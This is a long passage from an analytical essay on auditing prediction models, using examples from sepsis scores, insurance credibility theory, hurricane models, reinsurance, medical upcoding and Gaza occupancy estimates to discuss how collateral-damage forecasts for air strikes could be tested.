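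The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. No predictions score better on average than the true probabilities, which makes the Brier score a fair way to compare two models on the same patients. It is hard to interpret alone because rare events produce low scores. If the event rate is p, giving every patient that probability scores p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event that half the patients have but 0.0099 for one that 1% have. In the invented case of 1,000 strikes, if 40 were harmful, a model that assigned 4% to every strike would get a seemingly good score of 0.038 without distinguishing dangerous strikes from safe ones. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the model's score by p × (1 − p) and subtracting the result from 1, so that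 such a model scores 0.

### A score that ranks well but predicts too few events

Suppose an invented score gives 1,000 hospital patients one of three risks, and the hospital later checks what happened to all of them:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Events predicted | Events that occurred | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 14 | 2.3% |
| 8% | 300 | 24 | 51 | 17% |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 85 | 85% |
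| All | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 15% |

The AUC is 0.88, which many developers would be happy to publish, but the score predicted 100 events and 150 occurred, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.5. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%, they will leave the middle group untreated, although it had 51 events, an actual risk of 17%.

A risk score can rank patients well and still underestimate their risk. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a score for adults in primary care, which the researchers also tested on 440 patients from a Dutch teaching hospital. In that test, one version had an AUC of 0.84 but an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.5, meaning that the outcome occurred 1.5 times as often as the score predicted.

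Multiplying every prediction in the invented score by 1.5 would correct the total, but it would also give the top group a risk of 105%. Recalibrating on the logit scale keeps every risk below 100%. With b fixed at 1, the intercept is about 0.86, and adding it to each patient's logit changes the three predictions to roughly 2.3%, 17% and 85%. The predicted total now matches the 150 events. The AUC stays at 0.88 because the patients keep the same order. The Brier score improves only from 0.074 to 0.069, so an evaluator who looked only at that measure could easily have missed that the original score predicted 50 too few events.

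If the slope is also wrong, the evaluator can adjust both a and b or, with enough data, re-estimate all the weights. The evaluator then needs to test the adjusted score on new patients. Recalibration also depends on accurate outcome records. If the hospital had missed half the events, the same procedure would have produced a score that matched the records but underestimated the risk.

Scores still need monitoring after repair because patients and treatments change. European fertility clinics, for example, have tried to transfer fewer embryos at a time and have frozen more for later, which can make a model's predictions of live births less accurate. Hospitals may also measure a risk factor differently from the developers, though in medicine such errors are usually unintentional. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that heart surgeons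 have long used scores that their maintainers re-estimate periodically. It also notes that studies of machine-learning models often omit calibration, even when they claim external validation.

### Why the number of events matters

A validation study with a million patients reveals little about calibration if only five of them had the event. For the observed-to-expected ratio, the approximate standard error on the logarithmic scale is

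√((1 − p) / O)

where O is the number of events and p is their frequency. When events are rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and the precision depends almost entirely on O.

In the invented case of 1,000 strikes, the model predicted 40 harmful ones. If exactly 40 occurred, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to predicted harmful strikes would be 0.74 to 1.35. With 10,000 strikes and the same 40 predicted and observed, the interval would be 0.73 to 1.36, so the extra 9,000 strikes would not narrow it. Even 52 harmful strikes against 40 predicted would give an interval from just under 1.0 to 1.7, which does not quite rule out a well-calibrated model. To estimate the ratio to within about 20% either way, the force would need about 111 harmful strikes, or nearly 2,800 strikes at a rate of 4%.

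The same effect appears in hospital data. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested a sepsis model in two age groups of nearly equal size. Patients under 34 had 7,647 hospital stays but only 54 cases of sepsis, and the AUC interval ran from 0.82 to 0.92. Patients over 69 had 7,808 stays and 550 cases, and their interval was half as wide, from 0.72 to 0.77.

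A calibration curve needs more data than a single ratio because it divides the events among different levels of risk. In 2019 Van Calster and colleagues cited a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without, but noted that the effect of event frequency on this requirement still needed study. By that rule the invented force would need 5,000 strikes. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope when there is less data. Researchers can also calculate the minimum for their own study, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did for *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

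### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before outsiders had properly tested it. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63, with a narrow confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64 because there were so many sepsis cases. They also found poor calibration. At their alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only a third of those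 with sepsis, missing 1,709. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Epic disputed the conclusions. Its spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had chosen a threshold that flagged many patients, had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, and had themselves found 183 patients whom it might have helped doctors catch. The choice of threshold affects the number of false alarms but not the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also pointed to a South Carolina hospital system where its system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths, Healthcare Innovation reported. That result bears on whether using the system saves lives, but it is weak evidence of whether its predictions are accurate.

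A better explanation is that the two sides were predicting different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect modelled the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. HealthITAnalytics reported that a later Michigan study put the model's accuracy at about 53% when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, a co-author of that study, suspected that the model's inputs encoded clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis.

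Michigan's result was in line with those from other sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

These results concern a model that Epic has since replaced, although more than 100 health organisations were still using it in August 2025. Version 2, released in 2022, uses a different type of model that hospitals can retrain on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems after local tuning. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than version 1 at every site. But the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged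 from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a threshold set at one hospital could fail badly at another. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The researchers also excluded up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site, because the patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count and the model had no usable score for them.

The new version's measured performance still depends on how the outcome is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran it on 198,494 encounters at a Boston-area health system and compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUCs were 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. They also warned that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the average gap between the score and the observed frequency of sepsis was about 5 percentage points under the definition that matched best. Only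 2.9% of encounters met that definition, so the average gap was larger than the average risk.

Because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, an evaluator also has to decide which score to test. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version 2 at three Massachusetts hospitals. They first took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This common method gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked at each hour of the stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62. Dutta's group saw a smaller drop, to 0.84, so the size of the drop depends on the hospital, the tuning and the exact method.

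The first method uses knowledge of the outcome to select the prediction. An evaluator of strikes could make the same mistake if planners ran the model several times before each attack. The rule in the invented case prevents this by counting only the last forecast before release.

### Reporting and bias guidelines

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* updates 2015 guidance on what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, and covers both regression and machine learning. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge a study's quality, which complete reporting does not guarantee. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool.

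The questions fall into four groups: patients and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Another review, *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, lists what each covers. Assessors check whether the predictors would be available when doctors use the model, how researchers defined the outcome, how and when they measured it, and whether the sample was large enough. The first Epic model would have raised concerns about its predictors because it used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who has ordered antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

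As for which measures to publish, in 2024 Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32. They recommend the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predictions for patients with and without the event, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which doctors would act. A threshold of 10% for advanced ovarian surgery implies that finding one cancer is worth up to nine unnecessary operations, so each false positive subtracts a ninth of what a true positive adds. At this threshold, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman the advanced operation would have scored 0.43, because nearly half of them had cancer. Although ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, at this threshold it was only slightly better than using no model.

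### Checking every patient in the same way

All these tests work only if researchers establish the outcome the same way for every patient, whatever their score. ADNEX nearly meets this condition. The women in the study were due for surgery whether their scores were high or low, so pathologists could examine both groups' tumours.

Sepsis scores are harder to validate. The definition that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 counts an infection only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed is therefore recorded as not having sepsis, and a low score for that patient counts as correct. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then help confirm it. The researchers acknowledged that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They pointed out that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version came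 into use, and that the old version had already been sending alerts. Both facts are reassuring, though a stable rate could hide a change in which patients received the diagnosis.

Hospitals can remove the effect of alerts by running a model silently, with the scores hidden from clinical staff. The Boston-area and Massachusetts studies of version 2 both did this, and their main AUCs of 0.89 and 0.86 lie within the range that Wong's group found with alerts switched on. Self-confirming alerts therefore probably do not explain most of the improvement over version 1. Silent running still misses patients whom nobody tested. For air strikes, an attacker that looks only where it expects harm will miss the model's worst errors. Outcomes would have to be checked by an investigator who does not know the forecast and who searches for the dead as thoroughly after a strike rated at 1% as after one rated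 at 40%.

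## How insurers test expected losses against claims

Insurers usually learn of a loss when a policyholder files a claim. They don't inspect every insured house each year, so their outcome records depend on these claims, which sometimes arrive long after the event. They also have to forecast hurricane losses, although severe hurricanes are too rare to provide as many events as the medical tests require. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, have the added difficulty of relying on loss reports written by the company they will have to pay.

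### Comparing actual with expected claims

The basic forecast is the expected loss per policy, which actuaries call the pure premium:

expected loss = claim frequency × claim severity

Frequency is the number of claims per policy per year, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 similar houses, each with a 5% chance of a claim, and the average claim costs $8,000. The insurer expects 100 claims costing a total of $800,000, or $400 per house.

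If an insurer expects 100 claims and receives 120, the actual-to-expected ratio is 1.2. This is the same calculation as the observed-to-expected ratio in medicine. Actuaries often model claim counts with a Poisson distribution, which suits independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. For 100 expected claims, the standard deviation is √100 = 10, so 120 claims is two standard deviations above the forecast. Even if the forecast is correct, 120 or more claims would occur about 3% of the time.

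The insurer then repeats the comparison within risk groups, because a total can hide where the error lies. The 120 claims might divide like this:

| Construction | Expected claims | Actual claims | Ratio | Standard deviations from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 60 | 84 | 1.4 | +3.1 |
| Masonry | 40 | 36 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| All | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | +2.0 |

Raising every premium by 20% would overcharge the owners of masonry houses and still undercharge the owners of wooden ones. But dividing the data into more groups makes misleading results more likely. Among 20 groups with accurate forecasts, about one will have claims at least two standard deviations from its forecast by chance, so the insurer should choose the groups before looking at the claims.

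Insurers also need to test frequency and severity separately. If the 120 claims averaged $6,500, the total would be $780,000, slightly less than the insurer expected, even though it had forecast 20 too few claims. A forecast of deaths from air strikes could go wrong in the same way, by predicting too few harmful strikes and too many deaths in each.

### How much weight to give the claims

When a policyholder with a few good years asks for a lower premium, the insurer has to decide how much of that record was luck. The premium usually reflects the expected experience of a whole class of policyholders, but *Introduction To Limited Fluctuation Credibility* explains that some differences in risk always remain within a class. Actuaries have worked on this problem since at least 1914, when Mowbray wrote a paper on workers' compensation that *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* identifies as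 the original one.

The classical answer gives the actual experience a weight Z and the earlier expectation the rest:

blended ratio = Z × actual ratio + (1 − Z) × 1

The amount of data that earns a weight of 1 is the standard for full credibility, in the terms of the Society of Actuaries' *Credibility*. The best-known standard is 1,082 claims. It comes from asking that the actual count fall within 5% of its true mean 90% of the time. In a normal distribution, 90% of results lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, and the standard deviation of a Poisson count with mean n is √n. So the requirement is

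1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, which gives n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

Both percentages are conventions. Narrowing the margin from 5% to 3% raises the standard to about 3,007 claims.

With fewer claims, the weight is the square root of the number of claims divided by the standard. For 120 claims, Z = √(120 / 1,082), or about 0.33, and the blended ratio is 0.33 × 1.2 + 0.67 × 1, or about 1.07. The insurer would raise its expected frequency by 7% instead of 20%. This adjustment is small for a result two standard deviations from the forecast because the rule is meant to keep premiums stable from year to year, not to test whether the forecast is right.

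*A Note on Full Credibility for Estimating Claim Frequency* accepts 1,082 claims as a standard for claim frequency alone, provided that the risks are alike and independent and their claim counts follow a Poisson distribution. It also objects that the number "still enjoys widespread patronage" even though it is known to be inadequate for estimating the pure premium, which also depends on claim amounts. Mayerson, Jones and Bowers write in *On the Credibility of the Pure Premium* that most of the early theory left out claim amounts.

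To account for claim amounts, actuaries multiply the standard by 1 + γ², where γ is the standard deviation of claim size divided by its mean. If most claims are small and a few are enormous, γ might be 3. Full credibility then requires 10,820 claims, and the weight for 120 claims drops to about 0.1. Some losses have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite, and then no number of claims meets the standard.

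Clustering causes a similar problem. Suppose every storm damages exactly five houses, so the 100 expected claims come from 20 storms. The standard deviation is now 5 × √20, or about 22, and 120 claims is less than one standard deviation above the forecast. Deaths in one building cluster too, so an evaluator who counted each as a separate event could badly overstate the evidence for or against a model. Counting harmful strikes instead of deaths removes that clustering, but it doesn't help if one outdated map caused errors in a dozen strikes.

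The classical rule also gives the remaining weight to the earlier expectation, regardless of how good that expectation was. An insurer's expectation may rest on decades of claims, but a new AI model has no such history, so pulling its ratio towards 1 would treat the developer's forecast as evidence of its own accuracy. In the invented case of 1,000 strikes, 52 harmful strikes against 40 predicted would give a ratio of 1.3, which blending would reduce to 1.07.

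A Bayesian version avoids this by making the evaluator state how far similar forecasts have been off in the past. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* connects credibility with Bayesian estimation, and the Society of Actuaries treats the Gamma-Poisson model as an important special case. In that model, if s is the typical relative error of earlier forecasts, measured as a standard deviation:

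blended ratio = (1/s² + actual) ÷ (1/s² + expected)

If 100 claims were expected and 120 arrived, the blended ratio is 1.10 when past forecasts were typically off by 10%, and 1.18 when they were off by 30%. If forecasts like those in the invented case had typically been off by 50%, its blended ratio would be 1.27, close to the raw 1.3. This seems the better method for a new model, although someone still has to defend the choice of s, the typical error.

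### Claims that arrive late

At the end of a year, some people have suffered losses that they haven't yet reported. Actuaries call these claims "incurred but not reported", and they estimate them from how quickly earlier claims came in. In this invented example, no claims arrive after 36 months:

| Year of loss | Claims known after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
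| First | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Second | 64 | 96 | Not yet known |
| Third | 72 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

If the insurer expected 100 claims in the third year, the 72 it knows about give a ratio of 0.72, but that ratio leaves out claims not yet reported. In the two earlier years, the count grew by a factor of (90 + 96) ÷ (60 + 64) = 1.5 between 12 and 24 months. Between 24 and 36 months, it grew by a factor of 100 ÷ 90, or about 1.11. Multiplying 72 by both of these development factors gives 120 claims, more than the 100 expected, so the year is probably a bad one.

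The projected 120 claims are weaker evidence than 120 reported claims. By this stage the insurer should have received about 60 claims, and 72 is only 1.5 standard deviations above that, even before allowing for error in the factors. The factors also depend on claims arriving at the same pace as before. If the insurer has started processing claims faster, the old factors will make the projection too high.

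Recent air strikes can look safer than they were for the same reason. Rescuers may reach bodies weeks later, and families who fled may not return to report a death for months. This matters especially when a force replaces a model mid-campaign, because people will have had less time to report deaths from the new version's strikes, and the evaluator may mistake the delay for an improvement. A fair comparison would use what was known about each strike after the same amount of time, say 90 days.

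Development factors can correct for delay, because insurers can measure it once the late claims arrive, but not for deaths that nobody ever reports. If an attacker closes every case after a week and never reopens one, its counts don't grow and the factor would be 1, the same as if its first reports had been complete.

### Testing models of rare disasters

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) lists 75 hurricanes that made landfall in Florida over 125 years, only three of them in Category 5, the strongest class. At that rate, Florida would need about 45,000 years to record 1,082 Category 5 hurricanes. The Commission nevertheless asks modelling firms to estimate the loss they expect to be exceeded once in 10,000 years, or to explain why their model can't.

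Firms estimate expected losses by simulating many thousands of years of storms and calculating the damage from each. Florida's legislature created the Commission in 1995 as a panel of experts to judge these models, and insurers may not adjust an accepted model when they use it to justify their rates. For each county, the Commission requires enough simulated storms to bring the standard error from sampling below 2.5% of the estimated loss. This makes the estimate precise, but if the simulated winds are too weak, simulating more storms won't correct it.

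To find out whether the answer is right, reviewers test the parts of the model separately:

| Component | What it calculates | Evidence used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | How often storms strike, and the wind at each place | Historical storm records and wind observations |
| Vulnerability | The damage a given wind does to a given building | Claims, engineering analysis, laboratory or field tests, inspections after storms |
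| Loss | What the insurer pays after deductibles and limits | Policy terms and claims |

There is much more data for testing the parts of a model than for testing the whole model. A single hurricane can supply wind readings from many places and damage records from thousands of houses. The Commission has its reviewers compare modelled winds with observations from particular storms, including Charley in 2004 and Michael in 2018.

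Some of the tests don't require data from a disaster. With everything else held constant, modelled winds must weaken as the ground gets rougher, and losses must not rise as the quality of construction improves. An evaluator could test a strike model in a similar way, for instance by adding five people to a building and checking that the expected number of deaths doesn't fall.

The Commission also forbids firms to use an error in one component to offset an error in another. Developers of collateral-damage models could be tempted to do the same. Suppose a model assumes ten people in a house, a 40% chance of collapse, and a 50% chance of death in a collapse. It predicts two deaths on average. If there are actually twenty people and the chance of collapse is 20%, the true average is also two, so a test of the total would not reveal either error. Correcting only the occupancy figure would then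 raise the forecast to four, twice the true average.

After the component tests, the model has to reproduce the losses from whole hurricanes without bias. The Commission requires claims data from more than two insurers, including Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, Florida's state-backed insurer. The storms must include Irma, Michael and Ian, plus Helene and Milton as far as data exist. Firms compare actual and modelled losses by construction type, county or a similar division, as a percentage of the insured value in the affected area. That value should include houses with no loss. A firm without those figures may use only the houses that had losses, but it has to disclose this. Leaving out houses with no loss inflates the loss rate, much as leaving out harmless strikes inflated Drinkall's casualty values.

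Passing all of these tests does not establish that a model's 10,000-year loss is correct. The Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and acknowledges that this can't necessarily mean the model "conforms exactly to known facts". A handful of recent storms can expose a bad model, but they can't establish how often the worst losses occur. Component tests of collateral-damage estimates likewise can't establish how often strikes kill a hundred people.

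Florida's system shows that a model can stay secret and still face outside review. Modelling firms would not reveal trade secrets in public meetings, so the legislature allowed closed meetings. The Commission also sends a team of specialists to inspect each model at the firm's premises. One inspection, of the public hurricane model at Florida International University, lasted three days, according to the Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025). A new standard for 2025 requires firms to document any use of AI, including training procedures and measures of effectiveness, but sets no minimum performance. In November 2025, five of the Commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics and meteorology, although its inspection team had specialists in both.

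Armed forces could copy the component tests more easily than the tests on whole events, since their engineers already measure the effects of bombs. But an insurer knows which houses it covers because the owners bought policies, while an attacker often has to guess who is in a building. Florida homeowners file the claims and insurers record them, so the modelling firm has to match records it did not write, whereas an attacker may have only its own records to match.

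### Relying on the insurer's own reports

Reinsurance is the closest commercial parallel to relying on one party's reports of outcomes. An insurer pays a reinsurer part of its premiums, and the reinsurer agrees to cover part of its losses. The insurer investigates the damage and settles the claim with the policyholder, while the reinsurer sees mostly what the insurer sends it. IRMI's *The Reinsurer's Right to Information* describes the insurer as essentially controlling that information, subject to the contract. If the reinsurer passes some of the risk to another company, that company depends on what the reinsurer received. The Dutch similarly depended on American intelligence at Hawija.

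Many reinsurers agree to accept an insurer's settlements rather than check every claim before paying. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit has explained that a "follow-the-settlements" clause requires the reinsurer to cover losses that the insurer settled reasonably and in good faith, even if the insurer was not liable. The New York courts describe the doctrine as preventing the reinsurer from "second-guessing" settlements. It doesn't protect fraudulent or collusive settlements, or payments that the insurer made while recognising no legal duty to pay.

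In return, the insurer owes the reinsurer a duty of "utmost good faith", which includes disclosing important facts about the risk. But according to the law firm Simpson Thacher, once a reinsurer has notice of a possible problem, the reinsurer is responsible for evaluating it or asking further questions.

IRMI reports that almost every reinsurance contract has an access-to-records clause. Morris, Manning & Martin's *Drafting Reinsurance Agreements* quotes a common version, which gives the reinsurer "free access at all reasonable times" to all books and records that concern the reinsurance. The reinsurer's auditors can then compare a reported loss with the documents in the claim file.

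A reinsurer's right to inspect an insurer's records has limits. One standard London wording covers only records connected with adjusting a loss, so a reinsurer that wanted a broader audit would probably be refused, according to Mondaq's *Reinsurers' Rights to Inspect*. A standard clause also doesn't override legal privilege. Foley & Lardner describe a case in which Transatlantic Reinsurance asked to see an insurer's communications with its lawyers about a large settlement and refused to pay when it didn't get them. A New York appeals court confirmed in 2004 that the access clause had not affected the insurer's privilege.

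Courts have differed on what a reinsurer can do if the insurer refuses to show its records. Locke Lord's *Reinsurer Access to Records and Common Interest* (2016) cites a 1924 decision as authority that a reinsurer can end its future obligations if the insurer breaches an inspection clause. But in 2015 another court upheld an arbitration ruling that a reinsurer's duty to pay did not depend on its exercising its right to audit, so a reinsurer may have to pay before it inspects the records.

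The system seems to work reasonably well despite all this, probably because the reinsurer pays for exaggerated losses and so has a motive to doubt the insurer's report. It can also read the file, and if the insurer refuses access, it can go to a court or an arbitrator. The insurer will probably want reinsurance again next year, when a reputation for padding its claims would hurt it.

War mostly lacks the first two of these safeguards. Survivors have the strongest interest in challenging a low count, but they have no contract with the attacker and usually cannot make it open its files. Allies do deal with each other repeatedly, sharing targets and intelligence for years, and a coalition could write an access-to-records clause into its agreements. A parliament could also make access a condition of funding a campaign. But allies and parliaments would be checking their own side, and neither loses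 anything when a foreign civilian goes uncounted.

An insurer gains by overstating losses to its reinsurer, whereas an attacker is more likely to understate the harm it caused. An auditor can open the file on each exaggerated claim, but a death the attacker never recorded has no file. An auditor who began with the attacker's list of harmful strikes could confirm every entry and still miss a strike that killed twenty people. Audits of strikes would therefore have to begin with the list of all weapons released.

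## Auditing inputs supplied by the party being judged

A list of all weapons released lets an auditor find strikes that nobody recorded as harmful, but it does not show whether planners gave the model the right facts about each target. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the number of people present, so if a planner enters half the true number, even a good model will forecast half as many deaths as it should. The planner usually works for the force that wants to carry out the strike, and outsiders rarely learn where the planner's count came from.

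In a hypothetical strike, a planner enters 4 as the number of people in a building. The model gives each a 50% risk of death, so it predicts 2 deaths. There were actually 12 people inside, and 7 of them died.

| Calculation for the invented strike | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Model with the planner's 4 occupants | 2 |
| Same model with the true 12 occupants | 6 |
| Deaths that occurred | 7 |

The forecast was 5 deaths too low. The wrong input accounts for 4 of the 5 (6 − 2), and the model or chance accounts for the other (7 − 6). Chance alone could easily explain that one, since 7 or more of the 12 people would die about 39% of the time if each had an independent 50% risk. Deaths in the same building are also somewhat correlated, which makes larger deviations more likely. An evaluator who saw only the forecast of 2 and the outcome of 7 might multiply the model's death risk by 3.5 to match the outcome,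 which would raise each person's risk from 50% to an impossible 175%.

The 4 could be an honest error, such as a miscount from a blurred image. It could be stale, if four people lived there before relatives moved in. Or the planner could have chosen it strategically, to keep the estimate below the limit above which a senior officer must approve the strike. One strike can't show which of these happened, but the pattern over many strikes might. Random errors go in both directions and partly cancel out. Errors from stale data tend to grow with the age of the source, and a second analyst using the same source will repeat them. Strategic entries are biased in whichever direction benefits the person making them. Consistent bias doesn't prove intent, though, because an old census will also give figures that are consistently too low for a district that has since filled with refugees.

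### Patients who look sicker on paper

Medicine offers better evidence on strategic entry than war does, because auditors can read the patients' charts. New York State collects risk factors from hospitals for each heart-bypass patient and uses a model to predict how many of a surgeon's patients will die. It then calculates:

risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

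The hospital supplies the risk factors, and each additional illness it records raises the expected deaths and makes the same result look better. New York began publishing hospitals' rates in December 1990, and surgeons' rates a year later after the newspaper Newsday sued for them.

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues, 1994) reports that from 1989 to 1992 the actual death rate fell 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%, while the risk-adjusted rate fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The difference implies that expected deaths per patient rose by about a third. Patients may have been sicker in 1992, or hospitals may have recorded more of their illnesses.

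*Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) examined the risk factors that New York hospitals reported for heart patients. Between 1989 and 1991, the reported share of patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, and the share with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. Patients' health is unlikely to have changed that much in two years, but the comparison has no control group, and hospitals that had been careless about recording real illnesses now had a reason to be thorough. The rise was probably part correction and part exaggeration, but the totals don't show how much was due to each. The state's health department responded by checking for hospitals with unusual rates of a risk factor, comparing the reports with its other databases, and reviewing the medical records of a sample of patients.

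Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover older Americans at public expense, involves far more money. The government pays insurers more for sicker members, and it judges sickness mainly from diagnoses the insurers submit. Comparing these members with people in traditional Medicare would not isolate the effect of how diagnoses are recorded, because different people choose each kind of cover. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) instead examined whole local markets. A market's population gets no sicker when people switch to private plans, so if its average risk score rises as those plans gain members, the likely cause is a difference in recording. The paper estimated that private plans generated risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

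That estimate measures a difference in coding, which is not necessarily fraud. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every diagnosis, so their records may be incomplete. To find unsupported diagnoses, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, samples members and looks for a medical record supporting each diagnosis it paid for. CMS reported in 2025 that its audits for 2011 to 2013 had found overpayments of 5% to 8%. It announced that it would audit all roughly 550 eligible contracts each year instead of about 60, and expand its team of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000.

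In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down, on procedural grounds, the 2023 rule that let CMS project the error rate in an audited sample onto an insurer's whole contract. The government appealed, and CMS entered 2026 with a much larger audit programme while the amount it could recover was still in dispute. In January 2026 affiliates of the health company Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million, without admitting liability, to settle federal claims that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after the visit, sometimes many months later.

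Reading a patient's chart does not catch every false diagnosis code. If an insurer prompts a doctor to write down a doubtful diagnosis, the chart will support the code. Similarly, an auditor learns little from finding an intelligence note behind each occupancy figure if the planner's own headquarters wrote the note.

Hospitals and insurers gain by overstating expected harm, whereas a planner seeking approval for a strike gains by understating it. The planner's incentive could reverse once the force faces a test of its ratio of observed to expected harm, because overstating occupancy would then make its strikes appear less deadly than predicted. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume which way the figures are biased.

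### Occupancy inferred from phones

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) often estimated how many people were in a building from phone use in the surrounding area. They had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each several city blocks in size. According to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis that draws on press reports, an automatic system counted the active phones in each sector and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels. Officers then assumed that people had left a given building at the same rate as they had left the sector:

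estimated occupants = prewar residents × (phone use now ÷ phone use before the war)

If use had fallen by half, a building that normally housed ten people would be counted as holding five. The New York Times called this "a crude statistical model", in a report summarised by the Australian news agency AAP. The published descriptions do not show that the method used machine learning. But if a machine-learning model took that estimate as an input, an error in the estimate would make its casualty forecast wrong too.

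The formula counts a phone that stops working as a person who has left. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and that bombing had badly damaged the phone network. Suppose 20% of a sector's residents leave and 40% of the remaining phones stop working. Phone use drops to 48% of its old level (0.8 × 0.6), so the formula estimates 4.8 people in a house that normally holds ten. If people left every house at the same rate, the correct average would be 8.

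Even a perfect count of the people in a sector is little help in estimating how many are in one building. According to Just Security, people in wartime often cluster together. If half the residents of a hypothetical sector have left and the rest have crowded into a fifth of the houses, each occupied house holds 25 people. The formula gives the correct total for the sector but estimates 5 people in every house, which is wrong for both the occupied houses and the empty ones.

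Attackers also don't choose houses at random. Anonymous intelligence officers told +972 and Local Call, in an investigation archived by the AI Incident Database, that tracking software alerted them when a suspected militant entered his family home, which they could then bomb. If a man has just come home, his family is probably more likely to be there than the average family in a half-empty district. One officer said that in the first week they didn't really count the people in each house because they couldn't tell who was at home. Fortune (2024), also drawing on +972's sources, reported that some systems often misjudged how many other people were in the building.

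The prewar figures may also have been out of date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website, including population figures for each of the 620 blocks. Those figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or how the IDF used them. If the IDF used them for strikes, it would have undercounted many households, because more than a quarter of Gaza's people had not been born when the census took place, according to Just Security.

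The formula compares phone use with its earlier level, so young children's lack of phones causes an error only if families leave at a different rate from everyone else. This could happen if large families find it harder to leave.

The IDF rejects much of this account. It told +972 and Local Call that it examines each target individually and assesses the collateral damage expected from each attack. It told the Guardian that its strikes follow the rules of proportionality and precaution. According to the news agency JTA, it told the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful means and methods. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF said its data-processing tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

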